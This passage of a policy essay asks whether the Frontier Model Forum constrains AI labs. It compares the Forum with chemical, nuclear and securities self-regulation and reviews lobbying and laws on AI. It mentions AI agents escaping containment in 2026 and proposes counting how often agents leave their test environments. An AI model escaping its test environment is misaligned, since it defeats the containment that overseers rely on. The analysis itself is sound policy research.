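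The Forum also requires members to have safety practices of the kind that earned points in the study, so it selects for companies that score well. The Forum could deserve some credit if a company adopted such practices to qualify, but nobody has shown that Amazon or Meta did.

Some of the evidence predates membership. Two of Meta's 20 points rest on material from 2022, about a climate partnership with Carnegie Mellon University and a free course in deep learning. That was before the Forum existed and before the White House had asked for any commitments. By the study's cut-off, Amazon and Meta had belonged to the Forum for only seven months, and both scored well above every non-member. The four founders averaged 78 per cent. Their longer membership may have helped them, or they may already have been the companies most interested in safety.

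Wang and colleagues note that the Forum has published technical reports partly to help companies meet voluntary commitments. Those reports appeared in 2025 and 2026, too late to affect the scores, although some of the Forum's shorter briefs may have helped companies earlier.

To isolate the Forum's effect, researchers would have to score companies before and after they joined, then compare the change with the change at similar companies that stayed out. Suppose Amazon and Meta had averaged 50 per cent in April 2024 and 67 per cent that December, while comparable outsiders had risen from 40 to 47 per cent. The new members would have gained 17 points and the outsiders 7, so membership might account for the 10-point difference. That estimate assumes that both groups would otherwise have improved at the same rate. Much of the evidence in the study carries a date, so researchers could try to work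 out the earlier scores now.

The timing makes it hard to tell whether joining the Forum helps companies keep their promises. The founders launched it five days after making their promises to the White House. Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024, the day before the British government published the Seoul commitments, which both companies had also signed. An improvement after either date could be due to the Forum, the promises to governments, or the political pressure behind both. Comparing members with outsiders who made the same promises would help, but only two companies have joined since the founding, too few for a firm conclusion. The next company to join could provide a cleaner test if someone scored how well it was keeping its promises beforehand.

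### The Seoul commitments

All six Forum members were among the sixteen companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. According to the law firm Freshfields, each company's safety framework had to set out the level at which a risk would be intolerable, and the companies were to publish these thresholds before a summit in France in early 2025. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risks below the thresholds. As written, this promise of restraint goes further than anything the Forum requires.

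Four more companies signed later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR counted twelve companies that had published frameworks. In METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, as of December 2025, six signatories had published none: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices.

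By that count, all six Forum members had published a framework, compared with six of the fourteen other signatories. The difference is large, but it could reflect which companies join the Forum rather than any effect of membership. Anthropic had published its framework in September 2023, eight months before it promised to do so in Seoul. Cohere, G42, Naver and xAI published theirs without belonging to the Forum, so a company does not need the Forum's help to produce one.

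Publishing a framework is also the easiest part of the promise. The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, reported in February that most of the original signatories had not met every component of the commitments. It named Meta, a Forum member, along with Mistral and xAI. A count of published frameworks misses later weakening, because a company that loosens its framework still has one. Outsiders would need to see the test results and the decisions that followed to find out whether companies obey their thresholds.

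### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published more recent grades in its *AI Safety Index* in July 2026. It collected evidence on nine companies from public documents and a company survey, with a cutoff of 3 June 2026, and sorted it into 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew best and decided for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged their grades.

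| Company | Forum member | Overall score (maximum 4.3) | Overall grade | Risk assessment | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | Yes | 2.28 | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, through Google | 2.01 | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | Yes | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | No | 0.88 | D- | F | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | 0.87 | D- | F | C- |
| xAI | No | 0.65 | F | D- | F |
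| DeepSeek | No | 0.47 | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | No | 0.33 | F | F | F |

All four Forum members graded in the Index rank above all five outsiders, with an average score of 2.07 against 0.64. The institute did not grade Amazon or Microsoft, which are also members. None of the 37 indicators covers Forum membership, so members got no points for belonging. But companies did earn points on one indicator for answering the institute's survey. All four members answered it, and Z.ai was the only outsider that did.

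The members' lead is smaller where the experts judged results. The "current harms" grade draws mainly on safety benchmarks, safeguards and known incidents, while the risk assessment grade covers the tests that companies run and the outside reviews they allow. With the letter grades converted to numbers, the members lead by about one grade point in current harms and nearly two in risk assessment. Meta received a D- for current harms, below the C- that Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received, and one reviewer cited a jury's $375 million finding against Meta over child safety.

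The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't tell a company with poor safety practices from one that discloses little, and that it must assume official company reports are truthful. The experts chose their own weights, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check how much a company's ranking depends on one severe or lenient reviewer. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores do not certify how safely a model performs in use.

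The institute also campaigns on AI, and one of its indicators is whether a company endorsed a statement it organised in October 2025, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. One of the seven experts, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, which helped organise the lab employees' letter on pacing. The institute may well grade the whole industry harshly as a result, but it has no obvious reason to favour the Forum's members over their rivals.

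The Index has appeared four times, so it also gives a rough view of how companies' grades change. Between the winter 2025 edition and July 2026, Meta rose from D to D+, OpenAI fell from C+ to C, and xAI and DeepSeek fell from D to F. The institute added two indicators and a new expert in between, so the small changes mean little. None of these companies joined or left the Forum in that time, so the changes can't be used to measure the effect of joining.

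### Two readings of the same scores

Members' record is evidence against the simplest form of the charge, that they talk about safety but do no more than other companies. They had public evidence of keeping about three-quarters of their promises to the White House. Their lead over other companies was largest in red-teaming and in rewards for reporting flaws, which take money and skilled staff, and about half as large or less in public reporting. Companies that only wanted to look responsible would more likely have published plenty of reports and done little testing. But the study relied on the companies' own accounts of their testing, so this is moderate evidence at best.

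Whether the Forum is window-dressing, as defined earlier, depends on what it adds, and the scores are consistent with either answer. Members would rank highest whether the Forum had improved them or had simply gathered the companies that were already most careful. The second explanation probably accounts for most of the lead, because members differed from other companies before they joined and some non-members reached similar milestones on their own. The Forum may still have had a modest effect, but nobody has measured it.

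Members did worse on promises of restraint. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had each weakened or dropped an earlier pledge to pause. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the labs' voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have put a lasting alternative in place. Comparing members with non-members is of little use here, since four of the five non-members in the Index had no safety framework to weaken. But all four companies backed away from their pledges while they belonged to the Forum, and there is no public sign that the Forum tried to make any of them keep its pledge.

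## What self-regulation did in chemicals, nuclear power and securities

Other industries have run joint bodies for much longer than AI companies have, so the effects of membership are easier to study. Responsible Care, a programme of the American chemical industry, gave its members codes of conduct and for years expelled nobody for ignoring them. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspects every commercial nuclear plant in the United States. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) can fine a brokerage or put it out of business. Their records offer some evidence of which powers a joint body needs to change how its members behave.

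### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of the American public with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. Except near the plants, people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so an accident at one company hurt even the careful ones.

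The industry's main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded with Responsible Care, which its members ratified in October 1989. Every member had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes prescribed activities rather than results. One code required members to keep reducing waste but did not say by how much, so a company could comply by phasing out a solvent or using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress once a year, and the chief executive signed the form. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could revoke a company's membership but had never done so.

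King and Lenox could test the programme because factories have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the US government since 1987. They collected the reports for 1987 to 1996 from 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. Of these firms, 130 took part in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, predicted each plant's emissions from its size and branch of the industry, and scored the plant by how far its emissions were above or below the prediction. They therefore compared large makers of synthetic fibres with other large makers of synthetic fibres.

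Members improved more slowly than other firms, by 0.045 points a year on a scale where firms' scores had a standard deviation of 0.8. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with its own earlier record, the gap was no longer statistically significant, but few firms had joined or left during the period, so this stricter test had little data to draw on. King and Lenox found no benefit from membership in either test.

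They also compared the years before and after the programme began. After 1989, non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points and members' by about 2. King and Lenox suggested that the programme might have helped non-members more, by drawing campaigners' and officials' attention to them. If so, comparing members with non-members understates what the programme achieved. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox attributed the fall mainly to public pressure and more efficient production.

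A selection effect is still possible. Companies with plants that are hard to clean up may join to learn from others, and their slow progress would then be no evidence against the programme. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger dealt with this in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* by looking for reasons to join that came from the company's other plants and had nothing to do with the plant under study. In their example, political pressure over a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might make Dow keener to join, but it would not directly cut pollution at a Dow plant in Louisiana. If plants like the one in Louisiana become cleaner or dirtier when their owners join for such reasons, membership is the likely cause. The method assumes that lessons from one plant do not make it much cheaper to clean up another.

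Their working paper covers 2,735 plants owned by 1,523 firms between 1988 and 2001. On average, members' plants reduced their pollution per employee no more than comparable plants outside the programme, and in several versions of the test their toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee ended up 7 to 9 per cent higher. The version they published in 2013 used a larger sample of 3,278 plants. In it they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent, while pollution from all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year. The size of the effect is uncertain because the estimate changed a good deal between versions, but neither version found that membership reduced pollution on average.

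### Why weak entry rules attract poor performers

King and Lenox found that firms with higher emissions than similar firms were more likely to join Responsible Care. Economists call this adverse selection, and it happens because dirtier firms gain more from joining. Suppose the public rates a clean company's reputation at 8 and a dirty one's at 2 when it can tell them apart. If both join a programme with no outside checks, the public may rate each at 5, which raises the dirty company's reputation and lowers the clean one's. Membership also protects a company in court, because it can argue after an accident that it followed accepted practice. This protection is most useful to the companies most likely to have accidents.

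By this arithmetic, clean companies should leave, but King and Lenox saw no sign of that. Large firms and well-known firms were also especially likely to join. They had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation and may have thought membership was worthwhile even if it meant tolerating some poor performers.

A second problem is moral hazard. Once membership has eased the pressure from campaigners, a company can spend less on pollution control, and nobody in the programme will catch it. This would explain how joining could make a plant dirtier even if nobody planned to deceive anyone. However, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite Givel, who used formerly confidential association documents to argue that Responsible Care was a publicity effort to stave off regulation. Critics of the AI forums have no comparable documents.

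Adverse selection does not seem to have happened at the Frontier Model Forum, given its entry conditions and its members' lead on the White House commitments. But strict entry also leaves the companies with the weakest safety records outside, where the Forum has no influence over them. Moral hazard is the more likely danger, because the Forum has announced no checks on members after admission.

### Fewer accidents, and no effect from certification

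Responsible Care may have done better on accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied accidents at 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001. They define these elsewhere as accidents that killed at least one worker or put three in hospital. To isolate the effect of membership, they used reasons for joining that were unrelated to accidents. They estimated that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69 per cent. A second method, which compared members' plants with non-members' plants that were about as likely to be in the programme, gave a fall of 0.66 per 100. Even the smaller fall would have saved $180 million a year.

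The direction of the effect is more credible than its size, because the two estimates differ by a factor of more than four. Another of their results, a fall of 5.75 per 100 plants in accidents connected with process safety or breaches of the codes, is also a reason for caution. These accidents are only part of the total, so they could have fallen by more than the total only if other accidents became more common or the estimates cover different plants.

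The contrast between pollution and accidents fits the distinction between restraint and common-interest cooperation. An explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own staff, so a manager who learns a safer procedure from a competitor has good reason to use it. Toxic emissions mostly harm the neighbours, and cutting them costs money that rivals may not spend. Without penalties, the programme apparently helped companies make only those changes that were already profitable. None of these studies tested that explanation directly, but it is consistent with the two games described earlier.

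In 2002 the association announced that outside auditors would have to certify every member. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) describes the process. Certification began in 2005, and all members had to complete it by the end of 2007 and renew it every three years. Accredited auditors visited headquarters and plants to confirm that the company had a system for setting environmental goals, pursuing them and measuring progress, but they did not require it to meet any particular level of emissions.

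Two later studies compared members with other chemical companies before and after the change. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, followed 1,136 plants over the same years and found no such effect on accidents. These results do not rule out a small benefit, but they give little support to King and Lenox's hope that outside verification would let the programme achieve its promise.

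One likely reason is that the auditors checked companies' systems, and a company can have an excellent system for setting modest goals. Another is that government rules covered 75 per cent of the programme's original activities by 2002, up from 13 per cent in 1988, which left less for certification to improve.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The public's reaction stopped the industry from expanding for more than three decades, according to a 2011 review of nuclear power by the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which was looking for lessons for oil rigs. The utilities that owned reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979. The title of Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) refers to the threat that an accident at the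 worst-run plant posed to the owners of all the others.

James Ellis, a retired admiral who had led the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), explained its methods in a talk, *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (Ellis, 2015). All 26 American nuclear utilities belonged to INPO and funded it. Membership was not legally required, but Ellis listed an "ultimatum" among the details of how the system really worked. INPO evaluates plants, accredits training, helps plants with problems and analyses what has gone wrong elsewhere. It is a charity in tax law, whereas the Forum is a business league, and Ellis stressed that INPO does not advocate for the industry.

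An INPO inspection takes five to six weeks, and the inspectors return every 24 months, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report*. The inspectors include engineers on loan from other utilities, who have run control rooms themselves. INPO gives the plant a confidential numerical grade and briefs the utility's chief executive on the findings in person. Chief executives also meet at the institute's conference, and Ellis listed peer pressure among the reasons the system works. Responsible Care also brought executives together in the hope of shaming laggards, but there each company wrote the report on its own performance.

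A bad grade also costs money, because insurers take it into account. Devanney, who writes a blog on nuclear power, says a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. He traces this to the Price-Anderson Act, the federal nuclear liability law, which makes all reactor owners share the cost of a very large accident at any one reactor. Each utility therefore has a direct financial interest in how carefully the others operate.

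The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, backs up INPO with the threat of enforcement. King and Lenox report that INPO twice showed the NRC its assessment of a plant, after which the NRC inspected and, in one case, ordered a shutdown. The threat can be credible even if it is rarely carried out. Rees called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Devanney thinks much less of the NRC and gives the credit to INPO's inspectors, whom he considers far more competent than the government's.

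Most observers agree that the plants improved. Rees conducted more than a hundred interviews and described safety as appalling before the accident and transformed after it. Ellis showed that between 2007 and 2014 the median American reactor could supply about 91 per cent of its maximum output. That figure measures reliability more than safety and comes from decades after the institute's founding, so it shows that the industry was well run but not who was responsible.

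The change is hard to attribute to INPO because every nuclear utility joined, which leaves no outsiders for comparison. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger mention the same problem as a reason for studying chemicals instead. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* points out that the meltdown also led to more rules and more enforcement, so regulation became stricter over the same period. The utilities had their own reasons to be careful, having just seen how one accident could ruin an expensive plant. INPO probably contributed a good deal, given how closely it inspects, but nobody can separate its effect from the NRC's, and each may have been effective only in combination with the other.

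### FINRA and the brokerages

FINRA oversees American stockbrokers and the firms that employ them. Federal law requires nearly every brokerage that deals with the public to belong to it, which removes the choice about joining that caused adverse selection in chemicals. The brokerages fund FINRA, which writes rules, examines the firms and punishes breaches with fines, suspensions and, in the worst cases, expulsion. An expelled brokerage generally can't keep dealing with the public, so expulsion from FINRA is far more serious than expulsion from the chemical association would have been.

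FINRA in turn answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator. The SEC must approve most of FINRA's rules, inspects its work and hears appeals against its penalties. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had this arrangement in mind when he proposed a standards body for AI in July 2026.

FINRA has too much power to be window-dressing in the sense of leaving its members free to do as they like, but its critics say it uses that power too gently. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) collects their complaints. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favouring the brokerages that fund it over the investors it should protect. Whistleblowers have said that it does little about problem brokers at the largest firms. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, said the fines are so low that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay one occasionally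 "than devote the resources necessary to meet their compliance obligations."

Bennett's point applies to any penalty. In the release game, if a lab's rival waits, a 1-point fine would reduce the lab's payoff for releasing its model to 4. That is still more than the 3 it would get for waiting, so it would release the model. Only a fine of more than 2 points would change its decision.

The most specific criticism of FINRA is that it labelled no firm "restricted" in the first year it had the power to do so. The label is meant to warn investors about high-risk brokerages. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises on securities litigation, searched public records of customer complaints, regulatory trouble and brokers who had come from expelled firms, and found at least 13 brokerages that it thought deserved the label. Kahn reports no reply from FINRA. FINRA has a partial defence, because the rule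 gives a firm that meets the criteria for the first time one chance to avoid the label by cutting staff, and some of the 13 may have done so. SLCG, which earns its living from disputes with brokers, may also have set a low bar. Even so, if 13 firms came close, it is hard to explain why FINRA labelled none.

These criticisms show that legal powers and a government supervisor have not ended doubts about FINRA, which its members fund. They don't show how brokerages would behave without it. Membership is compulsory, so, as in nuclear power, there are no outsiders to compare members with, and a regulator that looks lenient may still prevent a lot of fraud just by existing.

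### Which conditions AI companies meet

The table sets the Forum beside the three older bodies.

| | Responsible Care, before certification | INPO | FINRA | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Voluntary | Voluntary in law, unavoidable in practice | Compulsory for nearly all brokerages | Voluntary, with entry conditions |
| Who checks members | The members themselves, with optional peer review from 1996 | Its inspectors, with staff from other plants | Its examiners | Nobody, according to its published rules |
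| Penalties | Expulsion, never used | Bad grades, dearer insurance, referral to the regulator | Fines, suspension, expulsion | None published |
| Government power behind it | None tied to the codes | The NRC can shut a plant | The SEC supervises it | None |
| Effect on conduct | No reduction in pollution; probably fewer accidents | Large improvement, shared with the regulator | Unmeasured; critics find it lenient | Unmeasured |

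Andrew King, who carried out the chemical study with Lenox, later wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or a threat of regulation to discipline their members, assess compliance clearly and impartially, and have a way to revise their rules. The Forum has only the last of these, since it can revise its guidance quickly.

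#### Shared reputation after an accident

Jennifer Nash, who studied trade associations' environmental codes, found that such codes appear only in industries that the public regards as unsafe or untrustworthy, such as chemicals. A bad collective reputation therefore helps to explain why companies set up self-regulatory bodies, but it does not make those bodies effective, since chemicals and nuclear power both had bad reputations and got different results. King and Lenox suggest that the results differed because chemical companies were defending their industry's reputation, which a trade association can improve by changing how people see a problem without fixing it. Nuclear utilities could not have relied on persuasion to recover from a second meltdown.

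AI companies are somewhere between the two. The agents' escapes in 2026 alarmed the public about AI in general, as Three Mile Island did about reactors. But a household could not switch to a safer nuclear utility, whereas a business that stops trusting OpenAI can quickly switch to Anthropic or Google. Labs also compete for staff by claiming to be more careful than their rivals. An accident at one lab can therefore bring the others customers and recruits as well as blame, which weakens the common interest that kept the utilities cooperating. No law makes AI companies share the cost of one another's accidents, as Price-Anderson does for reactors.

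#### A regulator in reserve

Offshore oil gives a rough idea of how much the regulator matters. From 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked was more than four times higher in American waters than in European waters, although many of the same companies worked in both. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling took the gap as a sign that differences in safety culture and regulation were responsible, since the work was equally dangerous everywhere.

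It also found that the American Petroleum Institute was a poor standard-setter for the industry because it was also the industry's main lobbyist. Company officials said its safety standards had become the "lowest common denominator", a level almost any operator could reach. The government had copied many of those standards into its regulations, so the weakness passed into law. The Forum says it does not lobby, which is in its favour. But its directors are mostly policy staff, whereas INPO's board consists largely of people who run utilities.

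AI has no equivalent of the NRC. The closest federal body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small office in the Commerce Department that tests models but cannot stop a company from releasing one. Kahn reported that its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after about three months, and that observers believed the office had lost influence in disputes within the administration. If a joint body discovered a dangerous lab, there would be no regulator with the NRC's powers to report it to. This is the condition AI most clearly fails, although a legislature could change that.

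#### Outcomes that outsiders can measure

King and Lenox could expose Responsible Care only because the law made every factory report its emissions. They noted that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. SLCG could check FINRA's empty list because brokers' complaint records are public. INPO keeps its grades secret, but insurers, and occasionally the NRC, learn enough to act on them.

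Outsiders have no such record for AI safety and depend largely on what the companies choose to publish. The closest match to toxic emissions would be counts of incidents, such as how often agents leave their test environments. Someone other than the company would have to collect or verify these counts for them to be useful, because a lab that looks harder for incidents will find more and appear worse. King and Lenox worried about the same bias in chemicals, where careful members may have reported their emissions more fully than non-members.

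Certification in the chemical industry is also a warning about the outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit. If evaluators only confirm that a lab has a safety framework and follows its own procedures, they will repeat what the chemical auditors did. To avoid that, they would need to report on results, such as whether a model above a danger threshold had the safeguards the framework required.

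#### Few firms, but fierce competition

AI companies compare best with these industries on group size. Mancur Olson, an economist whose work King and Lenox used, argued that small groups cooperate more easily because each member gains enough from success to contribute and can notice who is shirking. The Forum has six members, compared with 26 nuclear utilities and well over a hundred chemical firms. FINRA oversees thousands of brokerages, but it can rely on the law to bind them. However, INPO covered its whole industry, while a Forum member that slows down must worry about competition from labs outside the Forum as well as from fellow members.

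The small number of companies also helps less than it did in nuclear power because they have more to compete over. Much of Ellis's talk, subtitled "Why Does It Work and Why Can't It Be Replicated?", concerned competition. The utilities served separate regions, ran essentially the same technology and had no trade secrets to protect, so an engineer from one could walk around another's plant for weeks. Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation* reported that when the oil spill commission asked whether drillers could create a body like INPO, the obstacles included antitrust law and the risk of exposing proprietary information. Frontier labs face both obstacles, and their secrets are often the product. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic found one way around this by testing each other's public models without letting researchers into each other's laboratories.

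#### The speed of change

A reactor changes little in the 24 months between INPO inspections. Over the same period, the lead on Epoch AI's index would change about 15 times if each lead lasted seven weeks, the recent median. An AI lab that passed an inspection in January could be training a quite different system by the summer. Responsible Care was even slower. It took three years to start certification after announcing it, and two more to complete it.

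Inspectors of AI companies would therefore have to be present most of the time, as the promised evaluators are meant to be, or examine each major model before its release. Like INPO, they could use experienced staff from other companies, who would know what to look for. But an engineer from a rival lab would also see what the inspected company planned to release next.

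## Whether voluntary bodies delay binding law

Self-regulation does harm if a government accepts it in place of a better law. The third premise of the charge is that joining a safety forum earns the labs trust and political credit, and the fourth is that this credit displaces stronger rules. Companies in other industries have openly hoped for this. An officer of the American appliance makers' association once advised that the only way to avoid regulation was to "move faster than the government". Union Carbide used the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme as a reason to refuse stricter practices. Both examples come from *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998), a working paper on pre-emption, the use of self-regulation to head off a law. The finished article appeared in the *Journal of Law and Economics* in 2000.

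### How firms head off a law

The paper describes a contest between polluting firms and consumers who want less pollution. The firms move first and choose how much to clean up voluntarily, which may be nothing. Consumers see the result and decide whether to campaign for a law. If they do, both sides lobby, and the government adds a requirement whose strictness depends on how much each side spends. The firms then make and sell their goods under whatever limits apply.

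Campaigning is expensive for consumers. They have to learn what the pollution does to them, work out which rules would help, and organise, all before they pay for any lobbying. Let *V* be the strictness of the firms' voluntary controls and *Z* the total strictness that a campaign would lead to. Let *U* be the value a consumer puts on a given level of strictness, *m* the consumer's spending on lobbying, and *f* the consumer's share of the cost of organising. Consumers stay at home if

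*U*(*V*) ≥ *U*(*Z*) − *m* − *f*.

Firms that want to prevent a campaign do just enough to satisfy this condition, and only if that costs them less than lobbying and then obeying the law.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each unit of strictness is worth 1 to the public, and that a campaign would produce a total of 10 units if the firms had done nothing. Each unit of voluntary control raises that total by a quarter of a unit, because lawmakers build on what firms already do. If a campaign costs 4, then to prevent one the firms must offer a *V* at least as large as 10 + *V*/4 − 4, which means a *V* of at least 8.

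| Cost of a campaign | Voluntary strictness needed to prevent it | Public's net gain from campaigning if firms had done nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 9 |
| 4 | 8 | 6 |
| 7 | 4 | 3 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

When a campaign costs 4, the firms can offer 8 instead of 10, and the public is still better off accepting, because a campaign would leave it with only 6 after costs. When a campaign costs 10, the firms needn't offer anything. When it costs only 1, they would have to do more than the law would demand, so they may prefer to risk legislation.

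Maxwell and his co-authors tested the prediction that a greater threat of regulation leads firms to do more. Between 1987 and 1992, American factories cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 40 per cent, although the government did not regulate those releases at the time. Releases per dollar of goods were lower in states where more people belonged to the Sierra Club or the Natural Resources Defense Council, two conservation groups. The estimates allowed for the possibility that pollution affects who joins such groups. This is fair evidence that firms respond to the threat of a law, but not that they prevented one, since nobody knows which states would otherwise have legislated.

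### When the public loses

The public gains from pre-emption only under certain conditions, and several of them are doubtful in AI. Maxwell and colleagues assumed that voluntary controls are binding, for example because a firm has built them into its factory, but an AI lab can quickly rewrite a safety framework. Suppose the firms in the example promise 8, the campaigners disband, and the firms then slip back to 3. The public gets 3 instead of the net 6 that a campaign would have brought. It can start again, but it has to bear the cost of organising a second time.

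Consumers in the model can also see what the firms have done. Outsiders can't see what AI labs have done nearly as well, and if they overestimate how careful the labs are, the labs can prevent a campaign by doing less than the condition requires.

Voluntary controls that pre-empt a law may leave the public better off than fighting for one would have, but still far worse off than a well-designed law would. Maxwell and colleagues showed that lobbying tends to produce weaker pollution rules than would be best for society, because there are many consumers and each is tempted to leave the campaigning to others. Voluntary controls can be even weaker than the rules that lobbying produces.

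Firms can also influence the cost of a campaign, which the model treats as given. In the example, political spending that raises the cost from 4 to 7 halves what the firms must offer. In a model by de Bettignies and Robinson, some companies lobby for bad rules and then profit from looking like good citizens under them. A lab's safety commitments and its lobbying therefore have to be judged together.

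The effect of a joint body is ambiguous for the same reason. Companies acting separately leave costly restraint to one another, so an agreement among them can produce more of it, and Maxwell and colleagues thought antitrust law should allow such agreements. Their case is strongest when the public can check the restraint and rely on it to last. Otherwise, an agreement may only make it easier for firms to offer the same weak promise. In *Green Firms Bearing Gifts*, Lyon himself called the sudden turn to voluntary environmental programmes "strange, if not downright suspicious".

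### Members' lobbying and election money

Members of the Frontier Model Forum have lobbied against binding rules, though not through the Forum. In 2022, before the Forum existed, OpenAI argued to European officials that its GPT-3 model was not in itself a high-risk system, according to documents that *Time* published in June 2023. The final AI Act did not treat general-purpose models as high-risk merely because someone could use them for a dangerous purpose. OpenAI had asked for this, but so had other companies, and lawmakers had their own reasons for it.

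The clearest attempt to replace law with self-regulation came from governments. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed that the EU's AI Act should have makers of foundation models (large models that others build on) follow codes of conduct instead of detailed legal duties. Mistral, a French lab outside the Forum, had pressed for lighter rules. The proposal failed, and the Act as adopted puts legal duties on makers of general-purpose models and further duties on makers of the most capable ones.

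California's SB 1047 is the strongest case against the labs. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down and, from 2026, undergo yearly outside audits. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it. OpenAI argued that the federal government should make such rules, although Congress had none close to passing. Anthropic asked for changes and, after getting many of them, told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. His main objection was that it selected models by their size and cost rather than by how people use them. He did not argue that the labs were already regulating themselves, so the veto is better evidence for the charge of effective lobbying than for the fourth premise.

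OpenAI came closer to the fourth premise in March 2025, when it openly offered voluntary cooperation as a substitute for binding rules. In its proposals for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, it suggested that companies get relief from state AI laws in return for working voluntarily with the federal government. That summer, the *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were urging the Senate to ban states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate rejected the ban by 99 votes to 1.

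AI companies, executives and investors then put money into elections. Leading the Future, a political fund, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million promised. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It supports candidates who want one light national framework instead of state laws, and its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier models. Meta also set up political funds. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

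The pre-emption argument implies that a politician who expects millions of dollars in hostile advertising needs a stronger reason to sponsor a bill, so the labs can prevent one with weaker voluntary commitments. But the Forum's members disagree too much about regulation for this to be their joint strategy. Two of them have funded opposite sides of the debate, if Brockman's money counts as OpenAI's.

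### Laws built on voluntary practice

Lawmakers have also made some of the labs' voluntary practices mandatory. Tam's *United States* lists the state laws in force or on the way by late 2026. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the authorities. New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent compliance audits from 2028, under a law that began as SB 315.

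SB 53 makes a large developer's own published framework enforceable, with a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. The developer can still rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change. Anthropic, which had endorsed the bill before Newsom signed it, was therefore able to drop its pledge to pause less than two months after the law took effect.

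The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but following it is one way for a company to show that it meets its binding duties under the AI Act. The code's chapter on safety and security asks developers of the most capable models to adopt a safety framework, assess severe risks and report serious incidents. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code, and Meta refused. xAI, which is not a member of the Forum, signed only the safety and security chapter.

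These laws count against a simple version of the fourth premise. Safety frameworks began as company documents, and legislators would have found it harder to require them without working examples. But the same history could also mean that lawmakers settled for what the leading labs already did. SB 53 does not require outside audits, which SB 1047 would have required from 2026 and Illinois will require from 2028. The visible causes of the delay are lobbying and a veto, and no lawmaker is known to have cited the Forum as a reason to leave audits out.

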